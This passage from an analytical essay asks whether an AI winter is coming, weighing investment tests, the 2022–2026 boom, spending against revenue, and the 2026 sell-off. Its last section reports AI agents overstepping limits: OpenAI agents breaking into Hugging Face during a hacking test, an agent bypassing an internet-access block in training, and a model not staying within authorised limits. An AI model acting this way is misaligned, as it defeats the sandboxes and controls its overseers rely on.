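Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's rates to illustrate typical behaviour rather than fitting the model to AI data. They then compared the shapes of its curves with real trends in computer chips and language models. Their evidence of boom and bust comes from 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership) between 2017 and 2021. They also see a resemblance to the winter of the 1980s, but only in general terms. They conclude that another winter is "structurally plausible" but not inevitable.

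The model describes a form of overshoot without inflated promises. Its investors respond to real sales and still build too much, because everyone's new supply arrives late. If AI works like this, the bust would come even if researchers were honest. The model cannot represent displacement, because its related technologies only enlarge each other's markets. The equations would need another term to represent a rival that takes customers away.

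Roman and Bertolotti recommend softening the cycle with slower investment, open standards, shared knowledge, and public funding for basic research during downturns. Slower investment and public funding follow fairly naturally from the model. Sharing knowledge is harder to justify, because it should speed up diffusion, which helps destabilise the network. They answer that open standards can also spread connections more evenly, and that a network dominated by a few hubs is less stable.

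### Grunewald's 50 percent test

To forecast an AI winter, we need a definition that lets us tell clearly afterward whether one happened. In *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (March 2023), Erich Grunewald proposed a fall of at least 50 percent in yearly global AI investment from its previous peak. He put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 5 percent. He was replying to William Eden, who had predicted a winter because he thought AI systems were unreliable, unlikely to improve much and not very profitable.

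For comparison, Grunewald reports that investment in solar energy fell by 24 percent from 2011 to 2013, and private investment in cryptocurrency companies fell by 48 percent from 2018 to 2019. He also reports that corporate investment in AI fell by 49 percent from 2014 to 2015. That is almost enough to meet the test, yet deep learning was spreading rapidly at the time and hardly anyone thought AI was in winter. Yearly totals for a young industry can vary a lot, probably because a few large deals make up much of the money, so an average over two or three years would be safer.

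A fast boom makes the test easier to meet in another way. If investment goes from 100 to 200 to 400 and then drops to 200, the drawdown is 50 percent, but investment is still twice what it was at the start. Start-ups that had planned for 800 would be in serious trouble, while a researcher who compared funding with the first year might see no reason to complain.

Grunewald thought a winter would most likely come because AI systems stopped becoming more useful, for example if larger models no longer brought much improvement or companies ran out of good training data. He also mentioned regulation, accidents, war and a severe recession. None of these involves a better technique, so his forecast was about something close to overshoot. Displacement might not meet his test, since money that moved from one AI technique to another would stay in the total.

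He gave his 5 percent figure when investors were putting far less into AI than they do now. A commenter called aogara argued that spending on training could not keep growing tenfold every two years, because a single model would then cost $100 billion by 2032. In February 2024 aogara added "Or can it?" and linked to a news story about Sam Altman of OpenAI seeking trillions of dollars for chips.

### The dot-com objection and the "AI autumn"

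The commenter titotal objected that the dot-com bust would probably meet Grunewald's test, although nobody would describe 2002 to 2010 as an "internet winter". Internet use kept growing in those years, and companies got better at working out what was profitable. titotal put the chance of such a fall in AI investment above 30 percent but thought people would consider it unfair to call it a winter. Another commenter, NickLaing, also thought 5 percent was much too low, since a global recession could cut spending while AI development continued at nearly the same pace.

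titotal thought an "AI autumn" more likely, and gave self-driving cars as the example. In an AI autumn, investment continues at a steady rate and many people use AI for what it does well. But progress slows, some problems turn out to be too hard, and the hype dies down. Confusingly, Fenollosa uses the same phrase for the worst that could follow if an AI bubble burst, which is a different situation, since titotal's autumn does not begin with a crash.

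In his post, Grunewald suspected that self-driving cars had taken so long because driving consists of many tasks, and a failure at any one of them can cause an accident. The hardest tenth of the tasks takes longer than the rest, so the cars seem almost ready for years. But he had the impression that investment had not fallen much. He cited estimates that investors had put more than $100 billion into the technology since 2010, and over $12 billion in 2021, which was above the yearly average. The estimates come from different firms, and they stop in 2021, so they would miss any later fall.

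In his reply to titotal, Grunewald agreed that his test was permissive and that investment could halve without a "real winter worthy of the name". He had made the test easy to meet on purpose, to be fair to Eden. If even an easy test was unlikely to be met, he reasoned, a true winter was less likely still. He admitted he should have made this clearer. He also agreed that an AI autumn was possible, but he doubted that investment in self-driving cars had fallen by half, so he did not think they were a counterexample to his test.

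Grunewald's reply is reasonable as an argument that a winter is unlikely, but it doesn't help someone tell whether one has arrived, because even a halving of investment wouldn't settle the question. Measuring use as well as investment would answer the dot-com objection. NickLaing pointed out that both use and investment fell in the cryptocurrency slump of the time, which made it a better example of a winter.

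A test based on investment can also miss a fair amount of damage. The scenarios in Gulf Times' *What if the AI boom goes into reverse* include a mild correction, in which investment falls 4.5 percent, and a typical technology-led recession, in which it falls 6 percent. Even the mild correction would bring American share prices down by around 15 percent. Newspapers might well announce an AI winter under those conditions, but neither fall in investment would come close to meeting Grunewald's test.

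### Four invented cases

Suppose that the world spends $100 billion a year on AI, $90 billion of it on technique A and $10 billion on technique B. Three years later, spending has changed in one of four ways (in billions of dollars):

| Case | Technique A | Technique B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1. Spending halves, same technique | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 2. Spending rises, most moves to B | 30 | 120 | 150 |
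| 3. Spending halves, most moves to B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 4. Neither happens | 99 | 11 | 110 |

In cases 1 and 3, assume that companies promised too much and investors left because of it. In cases 2 and 3, assume that users tried both techniques on the same work and preferred B, and that nobody had oversold A in case 2. The definitions then give these verdicts:

| Case | Overshoot | Displacement (necessary) | Displacement (necessary and sufficient) | Grunewald's test |
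|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Winter for the field | No winter | No winter | Met |
| 2 | No winter | Can be a winter for A | Winter for A | Not met |
| 3 | Winter for the field | Can be a winter for A | Winter for A | Met |
| 4 | No winter | No winter | No winter | Not met |

The definitions disagree most clearly in case 1. A has lost half its money and nobody has a better technique, so a supporter of the displacement definition has to call this merely a slump, which is a strange description of a period when people lost their jobs. But if the number of people using A had grown by half in the same period, titotal would also object to calling it a winter, for a different reason.

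In case 2, specialists in A have lost two thirds of their funding while the field has grown by half. Whether they suffer depends mostly on how hard it is to learn B. Someone who looked only at A would think that AI was collapsing, but the total alone wouldn't show the shift from A to B.

Case 4 covers both ordinary growth and titotal's autumn, because the spending figures would not show that progress had slowed. An observer could detect an autumn only by measuring what the systems can do.

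Case 3 is the hardest to interpret. Spending on A fell by $80 billion and spending on B rose by $30 billion, so at most $30 billion moved from A to B and at least $50 billion left AI. On these figures, displacement explains less than half of A's loss, and overshoot looks like the larger cause.

But investors might have left because B is cheaper, rather than because of broken promises. If a dollar spent on B buys 2.25 times as much useful work as a dollar spent on A, the new spending buys as much work as $100 billion spent on A (10 + 40 × 2.25 = 100). Customers then get the same results for half the money, much as they did when general workstations replaced Lisp machines. The 50 percent drawdown still meets Grunewald's test, but the $50 billion drop in spending is a saving.

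## The boom since 2022 under both definitions

The current boom began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. Such a model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* (Storm, 2025). By early December 2026, AI shares had fallen sharply, but companies were still spending record amounts on data centres, and no rival technique had replaced language models in much of their work. This would not yet count as a winter under either definition, though it could be the start of an overshoot.

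### The warnings of 2025

Many users had expected a bigger improvement from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Senator wrote soon afterwards that it had made people more sceptical that larger models would lead to human-level AI. But by one broad measure, progress had not slowed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single score, gave GPT-4 (March 2023) 125.8 points, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 142.3 and GPT-5 150. Scores rose by about 9 points a year up to o1 and nearly 12 a year from o1 to GPT-5. People were disappointed mainly because their expectations had risen faster than the models improved.

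That autumn, Goldman (2025) reported in *We're not in an 'AI winter'* that many corporate projects were stuck at the trial stage, small start-ups found it harder to raise money, and buyers asked whether AI was paying for itself. The people she interviewed disagreed about what this meant. Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester said companies were correcting inflated expectations and still wanted AI. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG thought the trials were sensible testing and that it was "early spring". Senator cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95 percent of companies' generative AI trials were failing.

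Others worried more about the money. The share price of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had risen sixteenfold in three years, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025). The economist Servaas Storm argued that servers might be obsolete within two or three years and that suppliers could not build the planned data centres fast enough. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned in December 2025 that marketing had vastly overrated the technology. In *The end of the winters* (2025), Fenollosa accepted that a bubble might burst but thought "winter" was the wrong word for what would follow.

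All of these warnings were about overshoot. None depended on a better technique arriving.

### The argument that hallucination cannot be fixed

The boldest prediction appeared in the essay *LLMs are a failure. A new AI winter is coming*. Its author had founded a chatbot company in the 1990s that failed in the dot-com crash. The user voxleone posted the essay to the forum Hacker News in early December 2025 under the title *A new AI winter is coming?*, and it drew a long discussion.

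The essay concludes that hallucinations, the false but plausible statements a language model produces, are built into the technique. At each step the model scores every possible token, which is a word or part of a word, and the program adds one to the text. It always adds something, even when the training data contain nothing relevant, and after a bad choice it continues with text that fits the mistake. The essay puts the success rate at 60 to 95 percent depending on the task, and says that only experts can tell the good answers from the bad.

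The description is roughly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and a model can learn to produce it more often. External checks can also catch wrong answers that look right, as test suites can for code and proof checkers can for mathematics.

Checking a model's work makes a large difference on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, with nobody correcting its errors, finishes a 20-step task only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). If a check catches nine out of ten errors and the model then gets those steps right, its accuracy rises to 99.5 percent a step and it finishes 90 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why models could become much more useful without hallucination disappearing.

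Models got better at long tasks in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks of 214 minutes half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, so the comparison is approximate. A 50 percent success rate is also far below what most businesses need. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5, which was released about thirteen months earlier.

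The essay called the results of non-programmers using AI to write code "consistently disastrous". Professional programmers seem to have had a different experience, at least at Anthropic, which says its Claude models wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Anthropic, which knows more about using Claude than most companies do, was reporting that level for its own code a year after his deadline. Roger Schank feared in 1984 that AI would deliver late like this.

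The essay also predicted that the bubble would burst "fairly soon", that OpenAI would crash and that companies would cancel infrastructure spending. Share prices fell about eleven months later, but by early December 2026 the rest had not happened.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are the biggest builders of AI data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in January 2026 they planned capital spending of at least $640 billion for the year. After the first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put the plans at about $725 billion, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025. The planned total was $720 to $745 billion in July and $720 to $740 billion at the end of October. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late, which partly supports Storm's point about building speed. The totals include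 some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

It is harder to say how much AI earns, and most of the figures are unaudited:

| | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four companies | Over $210 billion | July to September 2026 | Unaudited company results |
| Anthropic's revenue | $16.96 billion | July to September 2026 | Interim figure in its share prospectus |
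| OpenAI's revenue, as a yearly rate | About $50 billion | Late November 2026 | Unaudited press report |
| Google's cloud revenue | $30.7 billion, up 103% | July to September 2026 | Unaudited; includes non-AI services |
| Amazon's cloud revenue | $46 billion, up 39% | July to September 2026 | Unaudited; includes non-AI services |
| Microsoft's Azure revenue | $33.2 billion, up 48% | July to September 2026 | Unaudited; includes non-AI services |

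The Anthropic figure comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). US rules require audited annual accounts in such a prospectus but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year. The most reliable number is therefore the $4.59 billion for all of 2025, from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026).

The OpenAI figure is less certain. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), a German report published on 4 December, takes it from the Wall Street Journal and adds that it was nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal target. Axios had reported almost $70 billion in September, citing unnamed sources. The two figures can both be right only if OpenAI's revenue fell or the reports define revenue differently.

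Using the lower figure for OpenAI and multiplying Anthropic's quarter by four, the two companies were earning about $118 billion a year, compared with roughly $730 billion of capital spending. That comparison is too harsh, because a data centre lasts for several years. The yearly cost of one year's building is

yearly cost = amount spent ÷ useful life in years

Spread over a useful life of five years, $730 billion of spending costs $146 billion a year. Over Storm's two to three years, it costs between $243 billion and $365 billion a year. If the companies keep spending $730 billion every year, these costs add up until the yearly cost reaches the full $730 billion, whatever the useful life.

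Cloud services bring in money from other AI customers too. Based on the growth rates in the table, the three cloud businesses earned about $39 billion more in the quarter than a year earlier. Adding this to the $118 billion would count some money twice, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend much of their revenue on cloud services. Microsoft alone received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter.

Anthropic nearly broke even on its operations, with a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Its reported net loss of $104 billion for nine months mostly reflects changes in the value of its convertible notes and derivatives. The bigger risk is that it has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, mostly of computing capacity. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI has reportedly reserved about $750 billion of computing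 capacity, or 15 years of revenue at its November rate. Both companies have to grow several times over to pay for this.

### What customers get out of it

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A year earlier, 27 percent were. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating earnings stayed at 37 percent. This is the best evidence for the overshoot view, because use spread without a larger share of companies seeing a profit from it.

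The McKinsey figure counts companies rather than dollars, so it would not change if those 37 percent were earning much more from AI than before. It also depends on executives knowing what AI contributes, which is difficult when employees use it for many different tasks.

Customers were still willing to wait for AI to pay off. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026) reports a survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026. None planned to cut their AI budget in the next year, and 73 percent expected to raise it. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier. AI customers had not started to leave, though they might, as expert-system customers did in the late 1980s after working out the running costs.

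### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors lost patience before customers did. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value in one day after their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) attributes the loss to heavy AI spending and weaker growth in the older businesses that pay for it. Growth in Google's search revenue had slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third, partly because people were reading AI summaries instead of clicking on links. Language models were displacing the business that funded them rather than an older AI technique.

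*The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq share index fell 10 percent, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, in the week to 20 November. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the day before, raising $91 billion, and by 25 November the shares were trading below the offer price. Nvidia's shares lost 23 percent in the week, although the company had just announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier.

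Disappointment with AI was only one of the causes. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) mentions the American midterm elections, in which voters backed local restrictions on data centres, and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in a personal scandal. Interest rates were also rising, which mattered more than in earlier years because the companies had begun to borrow heavily. According to PYMNTS Intelligence, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending.

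The companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out fared worst. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that bonds issued by CoreWeave, the best known of them, were yielding almost 18 percent, which means investors saw a serious risk of default. According to Fakti.bg's *Wall Street Journal* (2026), James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal thought that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers had already burst, but he could not tell whether the larger bubble was bursting too.

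Croucher thinks the sell-off reflects doubts about how companies finance AI rather than about AI itself. In *The AI Bubble*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) takes a harsher view, arguing that a bubble misdirects money and so does more damage the longer it lasts. The two views are compatible. Investors could be right to refuse to put more money into data centres at current prices even if language models keep improving, much as they were right about many internet companies in 2000.

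### How far spending would have to fall

*The Prospect of an AI Winter* defines a winter as a 50 percent fall in yearly AI investment from its peak. If 2026 is the peak, spending by the four largest builders would have to fall from about $730 billion to $365 billion. That is somewhat less than they spent in 2025, but well above the roughly $250 billion they spent in 2024. Even if Amazon, the biggest spender, stopped building, the total would fall by only 30 percent.

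Spending would also have to fall very fast for a drop of this size to show up in the total for 2027. The companies needed to spend about $215 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to meet their plans for that year. They would then have to cut spending by almost a third every quarter, to about $146 billion, $99 billion, $68 billion and $46 billion. In Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one large data-centre builder to announce a cut within six months, which is a much smaller event.

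A higher peak would make the test easier to meet. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. Half of that, about $580 billion, would still be more than the four companies spent in 2025.

The answer also depends on the choice of investment series. Senator cites Stanford's AI Index, which put corporate AI investment at over $252 billion in 2024. That series counts money going into companies, including acquisitions and share offerings. Anthropic's offering alone was more than a third of that amount, so the series could drop by half in a year without such offerings, even if data centre construction continued. Anyone using the test should choose the series before investment falls.

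### How the boom compares with expert systems

Senator compares the boom in language models with the one in expert systems that collapsed after 1987. He treats both technologies as ways of capturing human knowledge. A language model learns from text on the internet, which avoids the expensive interviews with specialists that expert systems needed. But nobody has checked the knowledge it gains, and people can hardly inspect it once training has spread it across billions of weights.

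The $252 billion that went into AI in 2024 is more than 80 times the roughly $1 billion that went into expert systems in 1985, even after adjusting for inflation. Research on large language models has also grown quickly. Senator found one paper with "large language model" or "LLM" in its title at the main American AI conference in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

AI hardware is in a stronger position than Lisp machines were, because some of the richest companies in the world make today's AI chips. A cheaper kind of chip could still displace Nvidia's, and Google already sells its own. But a larger related industry is unlikely to overtake AI hardware without aiming to, as workstation makers did with Lisp machines.

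Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. In "disillusionment", expectations fail, funding dries up and researchers stop using the name, as happened with expert systems. In "realism", the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technique is good for and build it into larger systems. In "explosion", the technique at least meets expectations and transforms the world, which he thinks the internet did despite its crash. He hopes for realism. The evidence from late 2026 fits the internet comparison better than the expert-system one, since share prices fell while use and revenue grew. But Symbolics had its best year in 1986, so good sales near the peak are weak evidence against a bust.

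### What could replace language models?

Yann LeCun, who led Bell Labs' work on reading handwritten digits, is probably the best-known critic of language models among neural network researchers. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling them "not a viable path" to human intelligence. He thinks that text contains too little about the physical world, and that a system that predicts one word at a time has no proper way to plan.

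His alternative is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a video clip into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network predicts the summary of a hidden or future part of the video from the part it can see. Because the system predicts summaries and not pixels, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. A robot can then plan by choosing the actions a₁ to aₖ that minimise

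‖P(s, a₁, …, aₖ) − g‖

where s is the summary of what the robot sees now, g is the summary of a picture of the goal, and P predicts the summary that will result from the actions.

Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta tested this in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained the system on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and moved a cup or box in almost three quarters of its attempts. Octo, a system trained to imitate people controlling robots, succeeded in about one in eight. This is a good result, but very few people use language models for this kind of task. The team also had to attach V-JEPA 2 to a language model before it could answer questions about videos.

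Other proposals compete with language models on the same tasks. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau presented a tiny network with 7 million weights that improves its answer over repeated passes. It solved 45 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of finding the rule behind coloured grids, and beat several leading language models that were thousands of times larger. But it needed separate training for each kind of puzzle, and its lead was brief. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored Claude Opus 5 at 97.5 percent.

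Diffusion models for text are the closest match in everyday use. They start with a blank passage and fill it in over several passes, in any order, so they don't have to commit to one word at a time, as LeCun and the Hacker News essay both complain that conventional models do. Shen Nie and colleagues reported in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) that their model was about as good as Meta's Llama 3, a conventional model of the same size. Similar performance is a respectable start, but it gives users little reason to switch.

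Some money has gone to the alternatives. LeCun left Meta and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. The five largest builders of data centres spend that much in ten hours. On this evidence, the alternatives have not yet displaced the dominant technique, though some earlier replacements also took many years.

### A successor from the same companies

The next technique may well come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. These companies have the researchers and the computers, and they would have good reason to look for something new if making language models larger stopped improving them. Most of the proposed alternatives are also neural networks and run on the same chips. The change would be much like Google's switch to neural translation in 2016.

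Under the stronger displacement definition, language models would then be in winter, even if their makers were richer than ever. For the field as a whole, the replacement would be growth. Engineers who know how to train language models would probably adapt quickly, since they would have the same employers and similar tools.

Owners of data centres might fare worse. If the successor did the same work with a tenth of the computing, demand would have to grow tenfold to keep the existing machines busy. Companies that had borrowed money could fail before that happened. Investors feared such a drop in demand on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train. Spending on data centres still rose afterwards, because people found more uses for cheaper AI.

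This would fit both definitions. A better technique would cause the losses, but they would be large because companies had built too much for the old one.

The four questions had these answers in early December 2026:

| Question | The boom since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Did promises exceed results? | Often on timing and profits; less clearly on what the systems can do |
| What money fell? | Share prices, and access to cheap borrowing; not yet yearly investment |
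| Was there a superior alternative, and did money and people move to it? | No, except on narrow tasks; about $1 billion went to LeCun's company |
| Did the abandoned technique return? | Does not apply, since nobody has abandoned it |

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also slowed some of their own work in 2026 because they could not control their systems well enough. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

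A broader pause came after an OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. A few days later Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

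Neither definition covers these pauses. The systems caused trouble because they could do so much, and no better technique had arrived. A defender of the overshoot definition could argue that a model that oversteps its limits has failed to deliver, since customers want an agent they can trust. But funders did not react as if a promise had failed. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that investors gave Anthropic $91 billion in November, although it had paused some of its own training and Amodei had publicly called for slower development of advanced models.

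A pause could later be mistaken for an overshoot. A company that shelves a product loses its sales, and OpenAI missed its revenue target two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It isn't clear whether the two are connected. If they are, investors who saw only the shortfall would conclude that demand was weak, when the product had not gone on sale. OpenAI's customers could also move to Anthropic or Google, which would hurt OpenAI without replacing the technique.

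Longer pauses would be more serious, especially if governments imposed them. Data-centre companies would still owe interest on their loans while their main customers trained fewer models. Hospodářské noviny's *Sledujeme první větší trhliny v AI boomu?*, a Czech report from late November 2026, says investors already expected more trouble getting permits for data centres after the midterm elections. These obstacles might not affect capacity already under construction, but could slow expansion in later years. Investment could then fall by half because of a change in the law that had little to do with whether AI worked. Military research money fell for much the same reason after the Mansfield Amendment.
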